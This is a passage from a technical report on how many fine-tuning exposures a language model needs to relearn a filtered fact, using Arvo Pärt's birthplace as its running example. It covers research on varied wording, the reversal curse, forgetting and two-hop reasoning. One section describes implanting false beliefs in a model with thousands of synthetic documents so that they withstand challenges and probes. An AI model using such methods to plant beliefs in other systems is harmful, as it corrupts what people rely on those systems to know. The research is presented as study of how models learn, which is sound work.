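Limiting the model's guesses to the right type of answer cuts the number of exposures needed from 24 to 10 if it spreads its guesses evenly, but only to 16 if it assigns a high probability to Tallinn. The same calculation suggests that medical codes need more exposures. The ontology has 18,961 terms, and a model that considered all their codes equally likely would need 22 exposures instead of 10.

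The toy model leaves out any benefit from already knowing about Pärt. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tested something similar by estimating how several properties of a term-code pair changed its chance of being learned in a given epoch, if the model had not learned it yet. Latent knowledge multiplied this chance by about 2.7, averaged over training. Each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of the code's frequency in the medical literature multiplied it by 1.44, but the term's frequency made no detectable difference. In the Pärt example, the term corresponds to the composer and the code to the town, so a well-known town might reduce the number of exposures needed, but a famous composer would not.

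A third property, the number of diseases that the ontology's annotations link to a term, had a factor of 2.42. The model probably also learned more about terms linked to many diseases, so this factor may include some of the benefit of a familiar subject. Speck and Shepard also found no difference between their real person and their invented one, but the real person appeared only four times in 2.5 billion tokens, so the model had learned little about him.

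The evidence is strongest for the effect of leaked hints. In the medical codes, the slower group needed almost four times as many exposures as the group with latent knowledge, and stronger latent knowledge meant faster learning. Latent knowledge made a sharper difference in the Gene Ontology experiment. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 codes and tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong before training and never saw during it. After training, it got 22 of these right (5.8%), mostly from the 40 or so for which it had shown latent knowledge. It barely improved on the rest.

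If Pärt's birthplace, Paide, leaked through the filter, fine-tuning on other composers' birthplaces might therefore be enough for the model to recall it, with no exposures to the fact itself. Such training should not help if the fact is absent from the model.

Such hints can survive even when a fact had only one source. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) takes facts that appear in a single Wikipedia article and tests how well a model retrained without that article can predict them. Some are "inferred facts", for which the retrained model still gives the right answer a higher probability than plausible wrong ones. Pärt's birthplace could be one of these if the remaining text connects him with Järva County, which has only two towns.

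A suppressed fact can also take fewer exposures to restore than a missing fact takes to learn. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks relearned most suppressed rules much faster than new networks learned them, until long fine-tuning removed the advantage. So if a model answers "Paide" after five exposures, the fact may have been easy to restore, or it may have been partly in the model already. To tell which, the tester has to record the probability of "Paide" before training.

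### The range for bare recall

A fact that the model shows no sign of knowing appears to need roughly 20 to 60 exposures. The lower end comes from Saka, where 20 passes gave full recall on the trained wording, but at a learning rate high enough to damage other abilities. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, most unknown facts needed more than 5 to 10 exposures, and at most 50, to be recalled in the trained wording. In the medical-code experiment, the average was about 38 or 57, depending on how unlearned codes are counted, and nearly a third of the codes the model had no latent knowledge of needed more than 100. The same experiment suggests about 5 to 17 exposures for a fact when hints of it have survived the filter.

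These figures come from different models, learning rates and tests, so the range is only a rough guide. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a model could produce a newly learned fact in response to one form of request but not another, so testing with a single question may overstate the number of exposures needed.

Pärt's birthplace probably needs a number of exposures towards the lower end of the range, because the answer is a familiar name, the trainer can fill every batch with this one fact, and the model doesn't have to learn anything else at the same time. O'Neill and colleagues' set of 24 varied examples per fact would reach the bottom of the range in a single epoch. The fifty sentences someone could write in an afternoon would reach most of the way to the top.

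## What the training examples must say for the fact to be usable

Fifty copies of "Arvo Pärt was born in Paide" would probably teach a model to name the town, and so would fifty different sentences about his birth. But O'Neill and colleagues compared the two kinds of training and found that a model can do much more with a fact it learned from varied sentences.

One experiment trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 247 invented facts, one fact at a time. In one condition, the model trained repeatedly on a single statement of the fact in two fixed formats. In the other, it trained on 24 different examples, which included rewordings of the fact, questions about it with answers, small scenarios that worked out a consequence, and contrasts with the common knowledge it contradicts.

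### Stating a fact and using it

The models then answered five types of question that had not appeared in training. One invented fact is that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. The table gives slightly simplified questions about it, with a counterpart for Pärt.

| Type | Question about Zorvathine | Answer required | Counterpart for Pärt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | What is its phase behaviour? | It melts below −10 °C | Where was Pärt born? |
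| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C? | It melts | What is Pärt's home town? |
| Application | How do you turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C | Where should a plaque marking his birthplace go? |
| Composition | Would a Zorvathine vessel holding liquid nitrogen stay solid? | No, the cold would melt it | In which county was he born? |
| Counterfactual | How does it react to cooling, unlike an ordinary metal? | It melts | Was he born in Tallinn, the capital? |

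O'Neill and colleagues graded each answer both strictly and leniently. Strict grading accepts only the conclusion the question calls for. Lenient grading also accepts an answer that states the relevant fact without reaching that conclusion. For example, an answer to the liquid nitrogen question that states only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C passes the lenient test and fails the strict one. The difference between the two accuracies measures how often the model can state the fact but not use it.

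Lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy after training on the repeated statement, but only 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples. These ranges cover both model sizes with LoRA and the smaller model with full fine-tuning. The varied examples raised strict accuracy on the application, composition and counterfactual questions, so the small gap doesn't mean that the models neither stated nor used the fact.

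O'Neill and colleagues increased training on the repeated statement from 24 steps to 192 to test whether more training would make the fact usable. The model still did well on recall and paraphrase questions, but it showed no consistent improvement on the three types that require using the fact. This result comes from a single training run.

The varied examples may also have taught the answers directly, since some of them worked through consequences of the fact. A second control used 24 varied prompts that only asked for the fact or restated it. Over 192 steps, the gap still fell from 27.4 points with repetition to 5.4 with these prompts. This result is more solid, since it covers 32 facts and three random seeds. It suggests that someone restoring Pärt's birthplace doesn't have to write any sentences about Järva County, and that varied ways of saying "Paide" would close most of the gap. However,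 the questions test short inferences from one new fact, and combining that fact with another through a shared entity may be harder.

### Why varied wording helps

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, produced a more extreme version of this gap and looked inside the models to explain it. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography covering birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They pretrained small GPT-2-type models on these biographies alone, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and asked the same questions about the other half.

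When each person had only one biography, the model memorised it almost perfectly but answered just 9.7% of the questions correctly. Five biographies per person, with different wording and sentence order, raised this to 96.6%. New wording in the same order gave 41%, and five shuffles of the same six sentences gave 70%. Repeating a single biography more often didn't solve the problem, even with a larger model and 1,350 exposures to each person.

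To see what the model had learned, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each detail at different points in a biography. In a model trained on one biography per person, the probe for the employer was right only 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In a model trained on the reworded and shuffled biographies, the probe was nearly 100% accurate from the start, before any of the details had appeared.

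The first model had effectively learned that whoever was born on 2 October 1996 and studied at MIT works at Meta. That rule reproduces the biography but doesn't help answer a question that gives only the person's name. When the wording and order change from one text to the next, the name is the only cue that always predicts the employer. The results for birth dates support this explanation, since the birth date always came straight after the name in the single biographies, and the model answered 33% of questions about it, far more than for most other details.

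The picture of keys from the section on training steps shows roughly how large this effect could be. Suppose the internal state just before "Paide" is the sum of two unrelated parts of equal size, one from Pärt's name and one from the wording. Suppose also that training on one repeated sentence raises the score for Paide in that sentence from −7 to +2, which gives Paide a probability of 88%. Half of this rise of 9 depends on the wording. A question with new wording gets only the other half, which raises Paide's score to −2.5 and its probability to 8%.

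With 24 unrelated wordings, every example strengthens the part of the score that comes from the name, while the part from each wording is strengthened only by its own example. The name then accounts for 24/25 of the rise, and a new question reaches a score of 1.64, or 84%. These numbers are invented, and real wordings overlap. But the calculation also suggests why 192 steps of repetition helped so little. Once the model predicts a sentence well, training on more copies of it barely changes the weights.

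Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models only on these biographies, so their results probably exaggerate the problem for a filtered model. They also found that including several varied biographies of some people made the model better at answering questions about people who had only one. A filtered model already has this benefit from pretraining. The Qwen3 models did too, but repetition still left them with a gap of 26 to 28 points.

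These experiments suggest that if every training sentence begins "Arvo Pärt, born on 11 September 1935 in", the date may become part of the cue for Paide. The trainer can avoid this by leaving the date out of most sentences and using Pärt's full name instead of "he" or "the composer". In the biographies, replacing pronouns with the full name also tied the details more closely to the person.

### Which name comes first

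Fifty varied sentences can still share a weakness if they all mention Pärt before Paide. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on statements about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They used 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all of which kept that order.

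| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These results are for the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, on prompts it had not seen in training. Part of the difference between 50.0% and 96.7% comes from the scoring, which required an exact match, because a name is easier to match exactly than a description.

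The models failed completely in the reverse direction. Berglund and colleagues also compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same set. In one run of the largest model, the correct name averaged −10.47 and the random one −10.28, and statistical tests found no difference in any run. Neither a larger dataset nor different training settings helped. The smallest model saw each fact 300 times over ten epochs, several times the 20 to 60 exposures that bare recall seems to need.

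The training loss largely explains why the model learns the link in only one direction. In "Arvo Pärt was born in Paide", the model has to predict "Paide" after seeing "Pärt", but never "Pärt" after seeing "Paide", so nothing in the training rewards the reverse link. Berglund and colleagues suggest that each update adds information about Paide to the model's representation of Pärt without making the matching change to its representation of Paide.

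The problem also appears with real facts, though the evidence is less direct. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues could not see GPT-4's training data, so they could not show that the order of the names caused this difference. The models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so the logic itself was not the difficulty.

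Later work showed that the failure depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one of the reversal tests for GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, compared with 0% for Llama. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

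Reasoning before answering only partly solves the problem. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts and then used reinforcement learning to train it to search its memory in a long chain of thought. The model still could not invert a fact directly, but it could suggest a name and check whether the fact held in the forward direction. It scored well above chance with this method, but well below a model with the facts in its prompt, because it often made mistakes when checking its own facts.

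Guessing and checking might work better for Pärt than for fictitious celebrities, because a filtered model could name a few well-known Estonian composers and then recall where each was born, which uses only the forward direction. Nobody has tested this on a restored fact.

"Who was born in Paide?" is also a poor test, because many people were born there. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out more generally that swapping the two halves of a statement doesn't always give a valid inverse. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by writing descriptions meant to fit only one person. For Pärt, a fairer question would be "Which famous Estonian composer was born in Paide?"

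The simplest remedy is to write some of the sentences the other way round, such as "Paide is the birthplace of Arvo Pärt". The reversed sentences have to be about Pärt himself. Berglund and colleagues included other facts in both orders to show the model the pattern, but it didn't help. Chaudhry and colleagues likewise found that adding reversed and inferred statements for one set of facts didn't help with a separate set. If the model learns the two directions separately, teaching both will probably take roughly twice as many exposures. Many uses need only one direction, including the county question, which starts from Pärt.

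### Whether later training erases the fact

The model also has to retain a restored fact through later training. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on twenty facts, one after another, and then tested it on the first nineteen under strict grading. It answered 1% of the questions correctly when they had used repeated statements for every fact, and 46% when they had used varied examples. On a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

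A further experiment by O'Neill and colleagues suggests that varied training does not fix a fact more firmly in the weights. They wrote one fact into the model in either style, then ten later facts in either style.

| How they wrote the first fact | Accuracy after ten repeated-statement writes | Accuracy after ten varied writes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

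The style of the later writes made an average difference of 37.6 points, while the style of the first write made no clear difference. Restoring Pärt's birthplace with varied sentences therefore makes the fact more usable but no better protected, because its survival depends mostly on the data the next person trains on.

The size of the weight changes may account for some of this. Twenty-four steps on one repeated sentence move the weights further than 24 steps on varied examples, and larger movements tend to cause more forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for the size of the changes, so variety itself may contribute less than the full 37.6 points. They also added a penalty that kept successive LoRA updates in separate directions, but it made little difference to final accuracy.

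Another approach is distillation, in which the model trains to match the answers of a copy that has the fact in its prompt. The model then answered 13 to 31% of the questions about earlier facts correctly, depending on the version of distillation. This was better than with repetition but worse than with direct training on varied examples.

A model often retains some trace of a fact it has forgotten. After twenty repeated-statement writes, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases across three training runs. In those cases, a standard statement of the fact retained a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the fact was written. Of the wrong answers, 68.8% contained material from a fact written later. In this report's terms, the forgotten facts look suppressed rather than absent, but O'Neill and colleagues measured only one statement per fact and did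 not try to recover any of them.

A model can keep most of its gain in log-probability for an answer and still stop giving that answer. As a rough example, suppose training raises the probability of Paide from 0.001 to almost 1, a gain of 6.9 in log-probability. If 69% of that gain remains, Paide's probability is about 12%. That is over a hundred times its original level, but the model will still answer with a more recently trained town if that town has a higher probability.

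Twenty writes also damaged the model more generally. Even with varied examples, its average score on a small set of mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. It could still answer 77.4% of the application and composition questions when the written facts were put back in its prompt, so a failure to reason doesn't explain most of the forgetting. Restoring a single fact would avoid most of these problems. For twenty facts, it would probably be better to mix all the examples into one training run.

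### Training on thousands of documents

Some researchers use far more text for each fact. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes many news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a chosen fact as true, and researchers train the target model on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F (the real figure is about 350 °F). For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

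The tests measured how deeply the model believed the fact, meaning how closely it treated the fact like something learned in pretraining. Some checked whether the model used the fact in indirectly related work, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Others challenged the fact, such as by telling the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false, or by having a second model argue against the fact for several turns. A third group used probes to check whether the model's internal activity for the fact resembled its activity for true statements.

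The implanted facts passed most of these tests unless they contradicted very basic knowledge, such as the law of gravity. When Slocum and colleagues instead put a false fact in the prompt, the model used it but often gave it up if challenged. AlphaEdit, an editing method in the same family as ROME, did poorly throughout. For someone restoring a true fact, the first group of tests matters most, because a challenger would have little evidence against Paide.

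Variety helped here in the same way as in the much smaller Qwen3 experiments. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of different prompts used to generate them. Greater variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the fact, but it greatly improved the model's use of the fact in related tasks. Clear, consistent statements also helped, while realistic documents and credible-looking sources mattered much less.

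Slocum and colleagues tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and the model typically began to favor the false fact between 2,000 and 10,000. That is about 1 to 5 million tokens, or roughly 430 to 2,200 times the 2,304 tokens estimated earlier for 192 short exposures. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained 25 comparison models, each for one epoch on 10,000 documents about a single fact. They chose 10,000 to make the comparison strong and did not look for the smallest number that would work.

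Sutradhar and Roger also trained a model on 1 to 500 documents per fact to accept whatever fact appeared in a marked part of its prompt, then tested it on facts it had never trained on. Those results don't show how many documents it takes to store a fact in the weights.

Training this heavily on one subject has side effects. Without the added web pages and another precaution, Slocum and colleagues' models sometimes mentioned the implanted fact in answers to distantly related questions. Sutradhar and Roger found that their single-fact models became worse at distinguishing real people, places and things from invented ones.

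### Why a filtered fact should need less

In the cake experiment, the new documents had to outweigh the many recipes with a temperature near 350 °F that were presumably in the model's pretraining data. If a filter has removed Pärt's birthplace from that data, the model may still tend to guess a city such as Tallinn, but fine-tuning doesn't have to displace a stored birthplace.

In the toy model from the earlier sections, a single entrenched answer accounts for only a small part of the difference. A new answer that starts at a probability of one in a million needs about 30 exposures to pass 50%, compared with 16 for one that starts at one in a thousand. In a real model, a false fact conflicts with more than a single answer. Oven manuals, recipes and cooking advice all support the old temperature, and each can lead the model back to it when it has to use the fact.

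Slocum and colleagues' results support the idea that prior knowledge matters. In multiple-choice questions, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer predicted how well implanting the false fact worked, accounting for around 60% of the variation between facts on most of their tests. A filtered fact is true and usually plausible, so it should be one of the easier facts to implant.

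Among the facts Slocum and colleagues used, the closest match to a filtered fact is a group of supposed events from after the model's training data ended, which no training text contradicts. In the stricter of their probe tests, the probes could not distinguish any of these from true statements. But they give no separate document count for this group, and many of the events were already plausible to the original model. It is therefore only a reasonable inference that a filtered fact would need far fewer documents than the 2,000 to 10,000 they report.

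The facts Slocum and colleagues taught also involved more information than a birthplace. Each had several paragraphs of supporting background, including explanations and consequences for the model to learn, whereas Pärt's birthplace is a single link between two names the model already has. Their count also reflects training passes more than separate texts, since for the more plausible facts they could use many fewer documents and repeat them for more epochs without weakening the result.

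For some filtered facts, the model has learned a related fact that it could give as the answer instead. Pärt grew up in Rakvere, another Estonian town, and a filter aimed only at his birthplace would leave that fact in the data. A filtered model might then name Rakvere as his birthplace more confidently than if it were only guessing. The training sentences would have to distinguish the two towns, for example by saying that he was born in Paide and moved to Rakvere as a child.

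A model doesn't need thousands of documents to learn a fact for ordinary use, even when the fact contradicts its existing knowledge. Most of the facts in the Qwen3 experiments contradicted the models' existing knowledge, such as the claim that a metal melts in the cold. After training on 24 varied examples, the models could use the facts almost as well as they could state them. O'Neill and colleagues did not test whether their models would defend a new fact in an argument or apply it in a long piece of work, and larger collections may still be useful for those abilities.

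## Whether the restored fact joins a chain of reasoning

A model trained on varied sentences can draw short inferences from a new fact, but combining that fact with one it learned separately is harder. The county question ("In which county was Pärt born?") and the *Spiegel* question ("In which town was the composer of *Spiegel im Spiegel* born?") both require this, and both are much easier if the model can write out its reasoning first.

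### With and without written steps

With a chain of thought, the model answers the county question by recalling two facts separately. It first writes "Pärt was born in Paide", which it learned in fine-tuning. The name Paide is then part of the text from which the model predicts the next words, so it only has to complete "Paide is in" using a fact from pretraining. For the *Spiegel* question, the model first writes "Pärt composed it" from pretraining and then recalls the birthplace it learned in fine-tuning.

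Each recall uses the whole network, and the overall success rate is roughly the product of the two recalls' success rates. If the model recalls Paide 90% of the time and the town's county 95% of the time (invented figures), it gets the county question right about 86% of the time. A restored fact therefore needs to meet little more than the second of the three standards, recall under new wording, because the model has to produce the fact in whatever wording comes up in its reasoning. Recall under new wording can still fail, as it often did in Saka's larger model when the questions used the chat format.

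Without a chain of thought, the model has to produce "Järva" as its next word in a single forward pass, which takes the text through every layer once and ends in a prediction. In that pass, some layers have to turn "Pärt" into an internal representation of Paide, and later layers have to turn that into Järva. The computation can't return to an earlier layer to retrieve a fact.

Models often fail to combine facts in a chain of reasoning, even when they know those facts well. A model may get a two-hop question wrong although it can answer both of the one-hop questions that make it up. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Press and colleagues (2023) with naming this failure the compositionality gap.

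### Two new facts, or one new and one old

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether fine-tuned facts show this gap. They invented 693 trios, each with a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. In one trio, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on both facts from every trio, with each fact worded 30 ways.

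For 450 of the trios, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both directly and step by step, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. The other 243 trios were used for testing, and their two-hop questions did not appear in the training data. The training set had 68,580 question-and-answer pairs, and each model went through it once.

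All four models recalled the individual facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could reason step by step, but their accuracy was no better than chance when they had to answer directly. For the two open-weight models, Balesni and colleagues also compared the loss on the right city with the loss on cities shuffled at random between questions, and found almost no difference. This rules out the kind of partial progress that the toy model made, which did not show up in its answers.

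The design rules out several other explanations. The facts were invented, so they can't have been in the pretraining data, and the two facts of each test trio were always in separate training texts. The prompts included 20 worked examples that showed what kind of answer to give. An answer that also named the spouse didn't count, because it wrote out the intermediate step.

When Balesni and colleagues removed the step-by-step examples from Llama's training data, its one-hop accuracy stayed about the same, but it did much worse on two-hop questions even with a chain of thought. Training on tens of thousands of short answers had presumably made the model less likely to reason before answering. Training on fifty sentences about Pärt should have a much smaller effect of this kind, but a tester can't assume it has none.

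A restored fact has an advantage over these invented ones, because the fact it must be combined with was learned in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues tested this case too. They made 17 small datasets, each linking about 20 fictional people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on one dataset at a time, then asked about the real things without naming them, for example what year Nadia's favourite language was released. The county question has the same structure, with a first hop learned in fine-tuning and a second learned in pretraining.

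| Question type | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New fact alone (Nadia's favourite language) | over 99% |
| Old fact alone (the release year of Scala) | about 65% |
| Both together, without a chain of thought | about 20% |

Two separate recalls at these rates would succeed about 64% of the time, so when the model answered directly, it missed roughly two thirds of the questions it could have got right. The 20% includes some lucky guesses, because Balesni and colleagues allowed only answers that appeared somewhere in the test set. But the result was clearly above chance, and the loss on the right answers was well below the loss on shuffled ones. Accuracy varied widely between types of question, so the average is a poor predictor for any one fact.

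This took about 100 training steps per dataset at a batch size of 4, with each fact shown in a single wording for 20 epochs, or 20 exposures. Bare recall took 20 to 60 exposures. At least in this experiment, the model needed no more exposures to use a fact in some direct reasoning than to recite it.

More of the same training might not raise the 20% much, since the model already recalled the new facts almost perfectly. Varied wording might help, as it did for the short inferences in the previous section, but Balesni and colleagues did not test its effect on this figure. They did find that none of paraphrasing, the learning rate or the number of epochs explained why the model was so much worse at combining two new facts than at combining a new fact with an old one.

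### Early layers and late layers

The order of the layers may be one obstacle. A forward pass goes through them only once, so the model can look up Paide's county only in layers after the one where Paide appears.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced this order in six open-weight models with prompts about real facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They copied the model's internal vector at a given token and layer into a second prompt that led the model to describe what the vector represented. At the last token of "Imagine", the vector yielded the bridge (John Lennon in this example) in 41 to 78% of cases, mostly in the early layers. The final answer, Yoko Ono, appeared at the end of the prompt, usually in later layers.

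In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge first appeared around layer 9 on average when the model answered correctly, and around layer 12 when it had learned both facts but still answered incorrectly.

Biran and colleagues then reran the failed questions, this time inserting a vector from a later layer at the same position in an earlier layer and letting the computation continue from there. For 32 to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. In many failures, therefore, the network contained the necessary knowledge, but in layers that the computation had already passed. The percentages are upper limits, because the researchers tried every pair and counted any success. A 32-layer model has about 500 pairs, so a few of the successes may have been luck.

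These facts were all learned in pretraining. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) examined where in a model a newly trained fact has to be stored. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B, a 32-layer model, on facts about 20 made-up people randomly paired with 20 large cities.

In one dataset, the new fact was the first hop, as in the county question. The model learned that a person lives in Tokyo and was then asked what language people speak in that person's city. In the other, the new fact was the second hop, as in the *Spiegel* question. The model learned who the mayor of Tokyo is and was then asked to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensō-ji temple.

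Feng and colleagues measured the right answer's rank among 20 candidates, where 0 is first and guessing averages about 9.5. They also repeated the training with some layers frozen.

| Layers they trained | New fact as first hop (county question) | New fact as second hop (*Spiegel* question) |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 only | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| Last 8 only | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| None | 9.3 | 9.5 |

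The model learned the new facts perfectly in all three training conditions, so a recall test would not have distinguished a model that could answer the county question from one that could not. Someone who only wants the model to state Pärt's birthplace can ignore where in the model the fact is stored, as the editing experiments in the section on training steps suggested. The location does matter for two-hop questions, and Feng and colleagues recommend writing a new fact into every layer.

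Ordinary fine-tuning spreads new facts unevenly across a model's layers. After training all the layers, Feng and colleagues reset some of them to their original weights. Resetting the last eight hardly affected recall of the new facts, but resetting the first 24 worsened their average rank from 0 to 5.1 in the first dataset and to about 1 in the second. Most of the new knowledge was evidently in the early and middle layers, where it can serve as the first step in a chain of reasoning.

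On this evidence, the *Spiegel* question should be the harder one. Three other models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B) also did worse when the new fact was the second hop. Biran and colleagues' account suggests the same, if the birthplace is stored mainly in the early layers. The *Spiegel* question doesn't name Pärt, so the model identifies him only partway through the network, perhaps after the layers that could have supplied Paide.

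By the same account, the county question is harder if the model instead retrieves the new fact late, by the final-token route that Nief and colleagues found. If Paide appears only at the final token, in the last few layers, the model may have no layers left in which to look up its county.

When Feng and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.000003 to 0.00001, OLMo still learned the new facts but did much worse on their implications. The fastest way to teach a model to recite a fact may be a bad way to make the fact usable. At the lower rate, eight exposures to each fact were enough, which took 20 steps for the whole dataset. But the test had the model choose among 20 candidates, which is easier than producing the answer unaided.

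### Why an old partner helps

Layer order can't fully explain the failure with two new facts. If each fact sat in a single random layer, the first would come before the second about half the time, and Balesni and colleagues point out that accuracy should then be around 50%. If each fact had two copies in different random layers, a copy of the first would come before a copy of the second five times out of six, but their models stayed at chance.

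They also tried to force the right order by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into layers 12 to 24. They then trained all the layers on the two-hop questions. The loss on new two-hop questions fell slightly but remained close to chance. In another attempt, they added a loss term that rewarded the model for representing the bridge at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the trios it was trained on but not for new ones.

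Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model represents the bridge, Hay, differently in the two facts. It learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but to respond to "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. The internal pattern that makes the model say a name need not be one that later layers can use to look up facts about that person. Writing the name down removes the problem because the model then reads the name as an input.

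Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, provide some support for this explanation. They trained several kinds of network on artificial facts and tested two-hop questions whose bridge had not appeared in any two-hop training example. A standard transformer answered almost none of them. A looped transformer, which runs the text through its layers again and so has a second chance to look up a fact, did no better than almost none. They then built looped models that pass the bridge to the second run as a token, as if the model had written it down. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when they were trained to predict only the answers. When the training covered every token, as it does for language models, accuracy on these questions rose and then declined.

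A new fact does work with an old partner, however, which suggests that the mismatch isn't the only problem. To explain this, Feng and colleagues propose that a model learns to use facts as steps in reasoning when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it already knows. It can then lower its loss either by memorising the consequence or by learning to look up the stored fact and reason from it. If it learns the lookup, it can also apply it to facts it learns later.

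To test this, they assigned an animal to each of 20 cities and taught models two made-up relations. If Tokyo's animal was the tiger, for example, a person who "dax" Tokyo also "wug" the tiger. They trained the models on both kinds of statement about 80 people, and then on only the first kind about 20 new people. Models that had learned the first 80 people's cities before their animals, or the two mixed together, could usually work out the new people's animals. Models that had learned the animals first did much worse, although they had seen the same sentences.

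The mechanism could also be transferred between copies of the model. Feng and colleagues isolated the weight changes from the stage in which a model learned the animals and added them to a copy that had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the animals implied by those cities improved from 9.1 to 1.1.

A filtered model has presumably built much of the machinery for connecting such facts, since its pretraining data are full of towns, the people born in them and the counties they lie in. It has nothing comparable for connecting two facts about invented people. This would explain the difference in Balesni and colleagues' results, which they left unexplained.

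A model's ability to combine facts may be tied to particular items. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models answered up to 97% of one-hop questions but only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as "When was X's friend born?" The researchers then added statements that combined two facts about some of the people. Accuracy on new two-hop questions about those people rose to as much as 78%, but for everyone else it stayed at 1 to 2% under all nine ways of writing the added statements.

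Balesni and colleagues' model reasoned directly about fictional people 20% of the time, although Karmim and colleagues' result alone would rule this out for anyone who had never appeared in a combined statement in training. The two results could both hold if only the bridge must already have linked other facts in training. Scala and Finland had linked many other facts in Llama's pretraining data, whereas the friends and enemies of the neglected people had never linked any. This explanation is tentative because Karmim and colleagues used models with at most 774 million parameters and only two kinds of relationship.

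For Pärt, the familiarity of the bridge suggests the opposite of what the evidence on layers suggests. The bridge in the *Spiegel* question is Pärt himself, and the pretraining data probably contain many statements like "the composer of *Spiegel im Spiegel* is Estonian". The bridge in the county question is Paide, a small town that has rarely served as a link between facts. Feng and colleagues used the same large cities as bridges in both of their datasets, so their comparison tests the position of the new fact but not the familiarity of the bridge. It is unclear which matters more, so the county question could still be the harder one.

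Special training can also close much of the gap. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports a method for internal reasoning that came close to written reasoning on two-hop questions, including a version where the fine-tuning data contained the necessary facts. Someone restoring a single fact would need a reason to use this method when the model can write "Paide" first.

### Changing a fact and its consequences

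Earlier research on model editing met the same problem. In 2023, Onoe and colleagues tested whether models could draw inferences from descriptions of new entities added to their weights, and Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE, a test made up of multi-hop questions about edited facts. RippleEdits, by Cohen and colleagues, then tested whether an edit also changes the related facts that depend on it. All three studies found that the methods of the time could store a fact without reliably changing the model's answers to questions that depended on it. In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues found that models often generalised more flexibly from information in the prompt than from the same information learned in fine-tuning.

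MQuAKE and RippleEdits are probably harder than a test of a restored fact would be, because many of their edits replace a fact the model has already learned without changing consequences it may have learned separately. For example, a model that has learned that a composer was born in Tallinn may also have learned that he comes from Harju County, the county around Tallinn, and editing the town doesn't change the county. A model with Pärt's birthplace filtered out could at most guess the county.

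A fact can also affect what the model learns next. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that models already knew, such as the continent of each place, and assigned an arbitrary word to each answer. Every European place might go with "crab" and every Asian one with "zebra". They fine-tuned a model on the words for some of the places, without explaining the rule, and tested whether it gave the right words for the rest. To get these right, the model had to use its knowledge of which continent each place is in.

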